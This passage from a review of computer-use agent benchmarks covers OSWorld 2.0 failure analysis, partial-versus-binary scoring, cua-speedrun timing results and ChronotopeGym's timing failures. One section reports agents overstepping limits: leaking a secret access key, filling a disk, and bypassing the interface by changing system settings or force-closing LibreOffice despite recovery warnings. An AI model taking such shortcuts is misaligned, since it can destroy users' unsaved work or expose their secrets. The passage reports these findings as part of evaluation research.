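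The best of these models failed about three quarters of even the shortest tasks, so length doesn't explain most of the failures. Toby Ord's simplest model, in which the risk of failure per minute of human work is constant, fits these results poorly. If the shortest tasks take 25 minutes on average and those in the middle row take 110, an agent that completes 24% of the first group should complete only about 0.2% of the second, but GPT-5.5 completed 16.7%.

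A better explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in what they demand. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, the average partial score across five models was above 70% on only 11% and below 30% on 44%. A person can easily close a moving pop-up or see that a video edit looks wrong, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may be unable to do either.

### Lost details and little repair

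Wrong clicks were the main cause of failure on OSWorld in 2024. Yuan and colleagues found that the leading agents on OSWorld 2.0 could usually operate the software and write code. These agents more often failed because they lost track of a requirement, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed the purchase-order task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked in the visible application and left the protected row intact, but missed a late approval for a colleague's software. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or programming interfaces in 77 of 108 runs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7.

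Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest when they must find and track information that the instruction does not provide. The raw scores offer limited support for this. Opus 4.7's partial scores were lower on media editing (44.0%) and tasks that involved following a tutorial (43.2%) than on tasks that required it to infer missing information (50.4%) or track many items (52.5%). Yuan and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on a review of individual runs to determine whether the agent had reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it.

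Agents also made few corrections. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work together took up less than 7% of each model's effort, measured by classifying the agent's activity in every five-step stretch. Depending on the model, 84% to 95% of the labelled runs ended with incorrect or incomplete details, so a lack of mistakes doesn't explain the low share. More checking would have found some of those errors while the agent still had steps left to correct them.

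In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this by dividing the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written list of requirements and established facts, and chooses the next subtask. An executor carries it out without seeing the history of earlier rounds. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and the manager marks a requirement complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

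With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks (8.3%) instead of three (2.8%). On a subset of 34 tasks, Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3%, a gain of about five tasks. These gains are consistent with the idea that poor record-keeping and checking limit agents. However, the harness gave Qwen direct access to a command line, while the 2.8% comes from Yuan and colleagues' tests with ordinary screen actions, so the extra tools may account for part of Qwen's improvement.

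### Damage that the score leaves out

OSWorld's original scripts did little to detect side effects. OSWorld 2.0 adds eight safety checks on some tasks and reports their results separately from the score. In one run, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. Another agent saw that the computer had 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

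Agents also took shortcuts when they met obstacles. Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in 45 of its 108 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 27, for example by changing system settings or forcing applications to close. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Such a shortcut could destroy unsaved work on a user's computer, even if it earns full marks on a benchmark.

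### Scores since August 2026

Companies soon reported much higher figures, but most of these are partial scores. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, so the same run of Opus 4.8 can appear as 20.6% on Epoch AI and 54.8% on Steel.dev.

Sai, an agent from the company Simular, earned a partial score of 73% on OSWorld 2.0. Its binary completion was 28.25%, according to Steel.dev, so it left more than 70% of the tasks unfinished. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) incorrectly reports the 73% as Sai's success rate and infers that the agent could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human help.

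The table gives both measures where they are available. A dash means that Steel.dev lists no binary result.

| System | Tested by | Partial score | Binary completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | Release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release |
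| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | Release not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | – | August release, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – | August release, offline tasks only |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.25% | Release not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified tasks and grading |

Opus 4.8's 20.6% should therefore be compared with Fable 5.1's 41.7%, not its 77.9%. Even this apparent doubling is uncertain, because the August release changed both the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic made further changes for its own test.

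Results for Opus 5 show how much the test conditions can matter. Anthropic first reported a partial score of 70.6%. A later Anthropic table, reproduced by the website Tabbit, gives a partial score of 75.4% and a binary completion rate of 39.6%. Snorkel AI lists two runs at the same reasoning effort. One had a partial score of 68.3% and a binary completion rate of 31.4%, and the other had 77.7% and 44.3%. The 44.3% matches 43 out of 97 tasks, so that run may have left some tasks out.

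Comparisons within one company's tests are safer. In Anthropic's table for the Opus 5 launch, Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.6%, up from 55.7% for Opus 4.8, which is probably a real improvement. In the later table, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by only 2.1 points in binary completion, or about two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The newer agents also get further on the tasks they don't finish. Fable 5.1's two scores imply an average of about 62% on its unfinished tasks, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 in June. Some of that increase may come from the modified grading.

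Models from Chinese companies have improved quickly too. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists a partial score of 58.3% for Kimi K3, compared with 22.1% for Kimi 2.6. Steel.dev reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 52.3% and completed 19.4% of the tasks. That is close to the best result from June, but Alibaba does not say which release it used.

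## cua-speedrun (2026): how fast agents have become

The leaderboards for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 rank agents by score, not speed. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released cua-speedrun, a platform that times agents from different companies under the same conditions. They tested 56 configurations on OSWorld and 21 on OSWorld 2.0. Each configuration combines a model, a harness and a reasoning-effort setting.

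The fastest accurate configurations took about a minute and a half per OSWorld task. A year earlier, *OSWorld-Human* reported that agents were practically unusable because they took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes.

### Why speeds had not been comparable

Task time depends on much more than the model. Research groups had run OSWorld on local virtual machines or cloud desktops, each group using its own harness and settings. Even the fixed pause after each action can distort a comparison. With a pause of 10 seconds, the longest in OSWorld's official agent scripts, an agent that takes 50 steps spends more than eight minutes waiting.

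Every agent on cua-speedrun works on the same kind of virtual machine, hosted by the cloud company Modal. Each receives screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels and can use the same mouse and keyboard actions. Timing starts with the instruction and ends when the agent stops or reaches a limit. The platform repeats a task if the infrastructure breaks down, but it counts the time if the agent fails.

The platform also splits task time into environment time and agent time. Environment time covers carrying out actions and returning screenshots, including any waits the agent requests. Agent time is the rest, mostly model calls.

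Before timing anything, Aggarwal and colleagues checked whether each click and keystroke arrived as intended. They tested 94 kinds of input with widely used control software, and 11 failed. The failures included typing ">" instead of "<" and dropping accented letters. Some harnesses also had faults. The one for Gemini scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down, and the one for Qwen3.5 carried out only the first of several actions. Such faults look like model errors and waste time, because the agent has to notice the failure and try again. After repairs, all 94 kinds of input worked in five repetitions.

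The platform cannot standardise the speed of the servers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use to run their own models. The companies can change that speed or their prices at any time, so the published times and costs apply to the period of the tests.

### How 50 tasks stand for 295

Live websites can distort both scores and times, so three reviewers examined all 369 OSWorld tasks, and Aggarwal and colleagues kept the 295 that all three considered independent of live public sites. Running 56 configurations on all 295 would still have been slow and expensive, so they selected 50 of those tasks.

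They described each task by the results of nine configurations, using both the partial score and whether the agent completed the task. Two tasks are close together if the same agents did well on both and badly on both. The selection program looks for the subset with the lowest value of:

E = 2 × (average distance between selected tasks and all tasks) − (average distance among selected tasks) − (average distance among all tasks)

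The study also divides E by a constant, which does not affect which subset is chosen. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's tasks are easy ones that every agent passes, and 30% are hard ones that every agent fails. The distance is 1 between an easy and a hard task and 0 between two of the same kind. A subset with 30% hard tasks then has an E of 0. E is 0.08 if half the subset's tasks are hard and 0.18 if none are. The program starts from 100 different subsets and swaps tasks in and out until E stops falling.

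To test the method, the researchers left out one of the nine configurations, selected a subset of tasks using the other eight, and compared the omitted configuration's score on that subset with its score on all 295 tasks. They repeated this for each configuration. The average error was 2.16 percentage points, compared with 4.02 for random subsets that covered all levels of difficulty.

Some of that accuracy is probably luck, because subsets of 49 and 51 tasks had errors of 4.36 and 4.21 points. Estimates of mean task time were off by 31.4 seconds on average, which is a large error for agents that take 90 seconds per task. The nine configurations also left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which turned out to be the fastest accurate models. Comparisons between agents on the 50 tasks are therefore more reliable than estimates of how each would do on the whole benchmark.

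Scores on the subset tend to be high. *OSWorld-Pro* reports a score of 83.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld, but the model scored 87.6% or 91.6% on the subset's 50 tasks, depending on reasoning effort. Leaving out live websites may have made the benchmark easier. Partial credit also raises the scores. At low effort, Astra fully completed 87.2% of the tasks but scored 90.8%.

### The fastest accurate agents

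The table shows some of the results on the 50 tasks. Reasoning effort ranges from low to xhigh (extra high), and Kimi K3's top setting is called max. Costs cover model calls but not the virtual machine.

| Model (effort) | Score | Mean task time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 61.8% | 74 seconds | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 86 seconds | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.53 |
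| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 89.6% | 101 seconds | $0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 91.6% | 136 seconds | $0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 89.6% | 141 seconds | $0.31 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 89.6% | 444 seconds | $0.50 |

Sonnet 5 is a poor choice on these figures, because Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher, took less time and cost about a third as much. Choosing between Opus 5 (low) and Astra (low) involves a trade-off, because Astra scored three points higher but took slightly longer and cost more. Both are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other tested configuration beats either of them on one measure without being worse on another.

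Which agents are on the frontier depends on which measures count. On score and time alone, the frontier includes Astra (xhigh) but not Gemini 3.8 Flash (low), which took 0.3 seconds longer to get the same score. But Astra cost 60 cents more per task, and few users would pay that to save 0.3 seconds. Astra at low effort is a more realistic alternative, since it took 38 seconds less than Gemini and cost 42 cents more, or about $40 per hour saved. That may be worth paying when someone is waiting at the screen, but not when the job runs overnight.

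Small differences in the table mean little. Each task is worth two percentage points, so 91.6% and 89.6% are one task apart. Five runs of Astra (low) had mean times between 86 and 92 seconds, while the 86 seconds for Opus 5 appears to come from a single run, so it is not clear that Opus 5 is faster.

Repeated attempts hardly helped Astra. At low effort, it earned full marks on 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Some of those six may be among OSWorld's faulty tasks. Four configurations from three companies tied for the top score of 91.6%, which suggests that agents have little room left to improve on these tasks.

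All the times include failed runs. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a study of agents at verification barriers, cautions that a lower average time with more failures is not evidence of faster successful work. Counting only successful runs does not solve the problem, because each agent succeeds on a different set of tasks. The problem is minor when comparing agents that score around 90%, but Luna's 74 seconds should not count as a speed record.

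### Fewer steps and fewer words

Most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from taking fewer steps. The open-source agents of that year typically needed 20 to 30 seconds per step and often took dozens of steps. Astra (low) still spends about 15 seconds on each step, but it needs only 5.9 steps because one step can contain several actions. Opus 5 (low) takes 14 steps of about 6 seconds each and finishes in about the same time.

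The fast agents also generate few tokens. Astra (low) generated 1,579 per task and Opus 5 (low) 1,795, while Sonnet 5 (high) generated 4,840. When Aggarwal and colleagues recalculated the times as if every model generated 100 tokens per second, the Astra configurations were the fastest of those with high scores.

At that rate, Astra's 1,579 tokens would take 16 seconds, but its agent time was 76 seconds. If its real rate is similar, most of the agent time goes to reading prompts, network delays and the harness. Faster generation alone would then save only a few seconds.

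### Agents and people on the same tasks

The students who set OSWorld's human baseline took a median of 111.94 seconds per task and completed 72.36% of the tasks. Opus 5 and Astra were faster on average, at 86 and 90 seconds, and more accurate. But the two sets of figures differ in several ways:

- The agents' times are means and the human time is a median, which probably works against the agents.
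- The students attempted all 369 tasks, including those that use live websites. The 50 selected tasks are also slightly short. They make up 16.9% of the 295 tasks but took the nine configurations only 15.1% of their total time.
- The human baseline counts completed tasks, so the fairer figure for Astra is its completion rate of 87.2%.
- The companies' servers might be slower or faster on another day.

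The person's experience with the software matters more than any of these factors. The students were new to the programs, while the experts in *OSExpert* averaged under 50 seconds on that benchmark's tasks. The best agents are therefore about as fast as someone new to the software, and probably still slower than someone who uses it every day.

An agent that takes 90 seconds is also still too slow to save time on a short task if the user watches it. In the earlier example of delegating a two-minute task, a user who watches the whole run spends 130 seconds, while one who does something else in the meantime spends about 59 seconds on average at Astra's completion rate of 87.2%.

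### OSWorld 2.0: 15 minutes and $7.39

On longer tasks, the agents are much faster than people, though not more reliable. The study used 52 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks.

| Model (effort) | Partial score | Mean task time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 76.9% | 1,237 seconds | $8.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 75.0% | 914 seconds | $7.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 67.2% | 828 seconds | $6.52 |
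| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 68.2% | 904 seconds | $6.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 59.9% | 2,052 seconds | $2.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 52.1% | 1,386 seconds | $10.01 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (minimal) | 34.0% | 1,516 seconds | $0.39 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 28.5% | 4,825 seconds | $5.63 |

Astra (high) took about 15 minutes. A skilled person takes roughly 1.6 hours on the median task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, more than six times as long. The human figure is an estimate across all 108 tasks and is for completed work.

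Astra's 75.0% is a partial score, so the average run misses a quarter of the marks. A user who gets a job back after 15 minutes may still have to spend time finding and correcting mistakes in it.

Only Astra configurations are on the frontier for score and time, which partly reflects which configurations the study included. The study did not time Claude Fable 5.1, and it tested Opus 5 only at low effort on these tasks, although Opus 5 has had partial scores of 68% to 78% in other tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) costs less than half as much as Astra but takes more than twice as long and scores 15 points lower.

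Astra did better on two other benchmarks of longer tasks. On MyPCBench, which involves a user's personal data and accounts, it scored 93.6% in 619 seconds, at a cost of $4.81 per task. On CUA-World, which covers many kinds of professional software, it scored 94.2% in 1,108 seconds, at $11.11 per task. Both benchmarks use an AI model to judge recordings of the runs, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from OSWorld's checking scripts.

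### Open-weight models

Aggarwal and colleagues tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without depending on one company's servers. None of the three (Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5V Turbo) reached the frontier for time or cost on either version of OSWorld.

At its highest effort, Kimi K3 matched Astra (high) with a score of 89.6% but took 4.4 times as long. Kimi generated tokens faster, at about 24 per second of task time compared with 16 for Astra, but it wrote 10,435 tokens per task, more than six times as many. At low effort, Kimi took only 150 seconds, but its score fell to 73.6%.

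Kimi cost $0.50 per task, less than Astra (high) at $0.64. It was still not on the cost frontier, because Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) scored higher at $0.11 per task.

The gap was wider on OSWorld 2.0, where Kimi K3 took 80 minutes on average and scored 28.5%. That score may understate what the model can do, since Yutori's leaderboard lists it at 58.3%. The study's harness for Kimi kept only the three most recent screenshots and a text summary of earlier steps, which may be a disadvantage on tasks with hundreds of actions.

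### When more reasoning saves time

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older and weaker model than Gemini 3.8 Flash, was slowest at low effort, which one would expect to be the fastest setting. The last column of the table shows task time divided by the number of model calls.

| Model | Effort | Score | Task time | Model calls | Tokens | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Low | 33.6% | 492 seconds | 56.0 | 1,598 | 8.8 seconds |
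| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Medium | 57.6% | 268 seconds | 32.5 | 4,125 | 8.2 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | High | 59.6% | 337 seconds | 37.9 | 5,167 | 8.9 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | 18.5 | 1,564 | 6.9 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 91.6% | 250 seconds | 29.1 | 5,365 | 8.6 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 87.6% | 348 seconds | 39.1 | 8,789 | 8.9 seconds |

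At low effort, the older model kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of typing it. At medium effort, it made 42% fewer calls. Each response was more than four times as long, but still only about 127 tokens, so the time per call hardly changed. The cost per task fell from $1.40 to $0.59, presumably because the model read fewer prompts.

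Extra reasoning saves time if it reduces the number of calls by a larger factor than it lengthens each one. Here, low effort would have been faster only if the calls at medium effort had taken more than 72% longer.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at low effort, so more reasoning had few wasted actions to prevent. Raising the effort to medium increased the number of calls by more than half and made each call longer. Task time and cost roughly doubled, but the score did not change. The model may have used the extra calls to check work that was already correct.

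A model's best effort setting can change when tasks are harder. On OSWorld 2.0, moving Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9% and increased its time by 48%. High effort added another 49% to the time but barely improved the score.

Some of these times change because the agent gets further with a task or gives up later. To rule this out, Aggarwal and colleagues also compared effort settings on tasks that a model completed at every setting. Astra completed 13 OSWorld 2.0 tasks at all four settings, in an average of 792 seconds at low effort, 753 at medium, 817 at high and 1,132 at xhigh. On these tasks, xhigh therefore took an average of five to six minutes longer than the other settings without any benefit.

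### The same model in two harnesses

The study ran GPT-5.6 Luna both through a simple harness that calls OpenAI's programming interface directly and through Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming work.

| Effort | Direct: score | Direct: time | Codex: score | Codex: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8% | 74 seconds | 75.6% | 145 seconds |
| Medium | 75.6% | 119 seconds | 67.6% | 189 seconds |
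| High | 81.6% | 161 seconds | 79.6% | 325 seconds |

Codex was slower at every setting, and Luna generated about 2.6 to 3 times as many tokens in it. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Luna's score in Codex fell by eight points from low to medium effort and then rose by 12, which looks more like chance than a real pattern, given that there were only 50 tasks and probably one run per setting.

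The repeated tests of Astra (low) also used Codex. Astra might be faster in a simpler harness, but Luna's results at low effort suggest that it could also be less accurate.

### Several actions from one look

Aggarwal and colleagues also measured how much time Astra (xhigh) saves by batching actions. When they made it take a new screenshot after every action, its task time rose from 127 to 183 seconds, but its score stayed at 91.6%.

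Batching reduced the number of steps by 57%, from 16.5 to 7.1, but the time by only 31%. Each batched step takes longer because the model has to plan and write out several actions. Astra generated about 290 tokens per step with batching and 155 without.

How much time an agent saves depends on how well it plans a series of actions. In five runs of a spreadsheet task that involved cleaning up a list of film titles, Astra (low) always earned full marks but took two to seven steps. In the longest run, which took 97 seconds, it entered formulas row by row and returned several times to the same dialog. In the shortest, which took 40 seconds, it selected the whole column, filled it with one formula and saved the file.

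Batching several tool calls had mixed results for Kimi K3. At maximum effort, it cut the time from 606 to 444 seconds and raised the score by four points. At high effort, it increased the time from 305 to 358 seconds and lowered the score by two points. This comparison is less strict than the one for Astra, because Kimi could put several actions into one block of code even without batching.

### When faster screenshots slow an agent down

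Most of the usual two to three seconds between an action and the next screenshot is a fixed two-second pause. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version, FastCUA, without this pause. It keeps the latest screenshot ready in the background and returns it in the same request that carries out the action. A click then takes 28 milliseconds, and a key press takes two to three.

They expected this to save time and ran Astra (low) five times with each version.

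| Average per task | Standard | FastCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Steps | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Agent time | 75.7 seconds | 93.9 seconds |
| Waits the agent asked for | 1.1 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Other environment time | 12.7 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Total task time | 89.5 seconds | 99.0 seconds |
| Cost | $0.53 | $0.91 |

FastCUA saved 12 seconds of environment time, but the agent spent 18 seconds more on its own work and requested almost four more seconds of waiting. The slowdown is unlikely to be due to chance, since even the fastest of the five FastCUA runs took longer than the slowest standard run.

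Screenshots now came so soon after an action that they could miss the application's response. In one run, Astra opened the Save As dialog but received a screenshot taken before it appeared. Astra requested another, which arrived 5.8 seconds later and showed the dialog open. The standard two-second pause would have made the second screenshot unnecessary.

Astra could have requested a wait of about 100 milliseconds, which would have been enough here. But Aggarwal and colleagues found that current models do not use short waits well, and note that developers have not trained them on desktops that respond at different speeds. With such training, an agent might keep most of the 12 seconds that FastCUA saves.

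The longer an agent goes between screenshots, the more it can miss on a screen that changes by itself. Batching lengthens the interval between screenshots, from about 11 to 18 seconds for Astra (xhigh). Chen and Wang found that timing failures depend on more than model latency, because information can also disappear before the agent observes it, or the agent can keep relying on an old screenshot.

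## ChronotopeGym (2026): screens that change while the agent thinks

An agent that completes tasks quickly on average can still be too late with a single click. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took about 15 seconds per step, while a Windows 11 notification stays on screen for five seconds by default.

*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 documented time limits of this kind. Short messages in Android apps last 2 or 3.5 seconds, a login code from an authenticator app lasts 30 seconds, and one widely used service gives people 60 seconds to approve a login on their phone.

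Chen and Wang compare 21 earlier benchmarks and find only four in which a late action can make the agent fail. Seven use recorded data, so nothing can change during a model call. OSWorld's applications do keep running during a call, but its scoring doesn't account for when an action arrives. Even OSWorld 2.0 has only six tasks in which the screen changes before an action takes effect.

In November 2026, Chen and Wang released ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks in which the screen changes during the model call. They designed it to find the moment a correct action becomes wrong.

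### Four events and four failures

Chen and Wang describe each response by the timing of four events:

1. The screen changes in a way that matters for the task.
2. The agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot.
3. The decision becomes fixed, and nothing can alter the action any more.
4. The application receives the action.

The screen can change at any point in this sequence, and the agent can fail in four ways depending on when it does.

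| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | An error message opens and closes between two screenshots | Keep watching during the model call |
| Stale | The agent acts on an old observation although a newer one is available | The agent types a login code that has already changed in the latest screenshot | Let new screenshots alter a decision in progress |
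| Invalidated | The action is right when the decision becomes fixed but wrong when it arrives | A "buy" order is on its way when the signal changes to "sell" | Deliver the action sooner |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The agent clicks where a notification used to be | Respond faster |

A single response-time figure cannot distinguish failures caused by slow delivery of a click from those caused by an outdated screenshot. In two runs with a disappearing notification, the click reached the application 400 milliseconds after the observation, and both runs failed. In one, the notification vanished after the agent could no longer change its decision, so only faster delivery could have helped. In the other, it vanished before that point, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it. A more recent screenshot would have shown that the notification was gone.

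The categories can overlap, so the order of events is more informative than the label. For example, a click that was correct when the decision became fixed but arrives just after a notification closes counts as both invalidated and late.

### Paused, Replay and Live

The five tasks differ in what changes:

- In Disappearing Notification, the agent must click a button that vanishes after 1 to 16 seconds.
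- In Moving Balloon, it must click a balloon that drifts across the screen or jumps once.
- In Expiring Authenticator Code, it must type a four-digit code that may change after two seconds.
- In Displaced Button, a banner may appear on a form and push the Continue button down.
- In Reversing Trading Signal, it must buy, sell or wait according to a fixed rule, and the signal may reverse.

An action succeeds only if it is correct when the application receives it. For example, typing a code from the screenshot counts as a failure if the application now shows a different code.

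Chen and Wang run the tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task doesn't change while the agent works, which is the assumption behind most benchmarks. In Live, it keeps changing. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but an answer that was valid at the start remains valid until the agent acts.

Comparing Paused with Replay isolates the effect of the changing images, which might confuse a model even without time pressure. Comparing Replay with Live isolates the effect of answers that become outdated. One agent, which combined a planner with a grounding model, succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay and 29% in Live. It had the same information at the same times in both conditions, so the success rate fell 67 points because the task continued while the agent was thinking.

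Each agent had to pass a task in Paused before Chen and Wang tested it for timing, so the failures in Live are unlikely to have come from poor clicking or misread instructions.

### Correct clicks that fail

In the simplest failure, Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model that Chen and Wang ran on their own hardware, took 5.3 seconds to click a notification that vanished after four. It identified the right target and succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial, but it failed in every Live trial.

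Actions that met the deadline could still fail because the screen had changed. On Moving Balloon (at 8 pixels per second) and Reversing Trading Signal, success fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live. The agent clicked where the balloon had been, or followed a signal that had since reversed.

For a target moving at a steady speed, the size of the miss depends on how old the position is:

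distance missed = speed × age of the position when the click arrives

A balloon that moves at 16 pixels per second travels 84 pixels in 5.25 seconds. The agent can reduce the miss by answering faster or by taking the balloon's position from a newer screenshot just before it commits to a decision.

Chen and Wang tested this second option separately. They kept the model call, the decision time and the arrival time the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks always missed when aimed at the original position and always hit when aimed at the latest observed position, although the response was no faster.

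### Why starting again can make things worse

When the screen changes during a model call, an agent can cancel the call and start again with a new screenshot, keep the original action, or update only the outdated part of the action, such as the click position or the typed code. Chen and Wang compared these three approaches. The table shows successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B. They did not report a restart result for the displaced button.

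| What changes | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | – | 100 |
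| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, restarting turned 100 successes into 100 failures. The original click would still have hit the balloon, which had barely moved, but the controller detected the movement and discarded the click. The new call started from the balloon's new position, which then went out of date while the model worked.

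Restarting more than doubled the response time on the balloon and login-code tasks, adding up to 6.1 seconds. An update took a median of 1.2 milliseconds.

Restarting worked almost every time when the screen changed once and then stayed still. Many everyday changes are like this, such as a dialog that opens and stays open until it is answered. In these cases, restarting takes extra time but usually leads to a correct action if there is no short deadline.

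Updating can correct where the agent clicks or what it types, but it can't fix a choice of action that is no longer right. When the trading signal reverses, the agent has to make a new decision.

The near-perfect results also depend on having an easy way to find the new information. Chen and Wang wrote the updates for each task, so the software already had a method for locating the balloon or reading the new code. In an unfamiliar application, an agent would need such a method for each target it clicked. Updates also worked less well with another model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which hit the balloon moving at 8 pixels per second in 69 of 100 trials, compared with none without updates.

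### A controller with 85.5% less delay

Chen and Wang combined these methods in a controller called Chronotope. It keeps observing the screen during a model call and checks the proposed action against the latest screenshot before committing to it. Depending on what has changed, it keeps the action, updates it or requests a new decision from the model.

When both used the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% lower than that of Agent S3, an open-source framework. Given 16 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in 100% of trials and Agent S3 in 88%. With eight seconds, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. Both failed when they had one second.

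These results suggest that Agent S3 typically took between 8 and 16 seconds to respond. An 85.5% reduction would bring that down to about 1.2 to 2.3 seconds.

Most of the saving, 61.4 of the 85.5 percentage points, came from generating less text. Before each action, Agent S3 writes out a check of the previous step, an analysis of the screenshot and a plan. It also calls a separate grounding model twice, and a quicker way of locating targets accounted for another 16.2 points. Chronotope also keeps its control software on the graphics processor to avoid moving data back and forth, but this reduced the total time by only 2.4%.

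The comparison favours Chronotope, because Agent S3 was built for longer work. Checking the previous step mostly wastes time in a single-click task, but it may prevent a failure in one that takes 50 steps. The five tasks do not test whether an agent that skips the checks would be as reliable on a long job.

The times also depend on the hardware. Chen and Wang used one NVIDIA GB10 processor, on which the 27-billion-parameter model generated about 12 tokens per second. At that rate, a 5.3-second response can contain only about 60 tokens. Commercial services can be several times faster, but their models often write more and the network adds delay. On other systems, the speed a balloon needs to escape an agent would therefore differ, though the same four failures could occur.

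### Watching between screenshots

Updating a click doesn't help if the agent never saw what it needed. Two other 2026 studies concentrate on such missed events.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 tasks, built on OSWorld's software, in which something important happens between two screenshots. On one web page, a cache error message briefly appears with an instruction to click Refresh. An agent that misses it keeps clicking the Login button. The timing of an action does not affect the score, so the benchmark mainly tests whether agents notice and remember events.

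OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7% of the tasks with 50 steps, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Alibaba model, completed 15.1%. Liu and colleagues then gave the small model selected frames from a recording of the screen, which raised its score to 17.4%, a gain of three or four tasks.

Their complete system scored 22.1%, but it also had a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, review the agent's progress and advise it. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own progress, the system scored only 11.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from GPT-5.4-mini's advice rather than from seeing more of the screen.

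Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, reported much larger gains on DynaCU-Bench, their set of 100 browser tasks. Their software checks the screen about three times a second and can add up to five images to each step. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short note on what has changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 38% to 82%, and GPT-5.4's from 37% to 57%.

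Not all of this comes from watching the screen more often. Of Claude's 44 additional successes, 25 were on podcasts, meetings and phone calls, where the answer is often in speech that an ordinary agent cannot hear. Li and Shi also added the parts one at a time:

| Added to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A more structured prompt, including a list of the elements on the page | 19 |
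| Images from between the steps | 1 |
| Transcribed speech | 6 |
| Written notes on what changed | 18 |

The images became more useful once the model wrote notes about them. With the notes in place, removing the images lowered Claude's score by 10 points. The images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points, though.

Extra observations help an agent notice events but do not make it react sooner. With the extra observations, Claude took fewer than half as many steps, but its average time per task rose from 41 to 46 seconds because processing them took time. On games, its successes fell from five out of ten to two.

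*Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on videos that keep playing while the agent decides what to watch and for how long. No model balanced accuracy and cost as well as people did, and the models most often failed by watching too much or too little.

### Preparing the answer in advance

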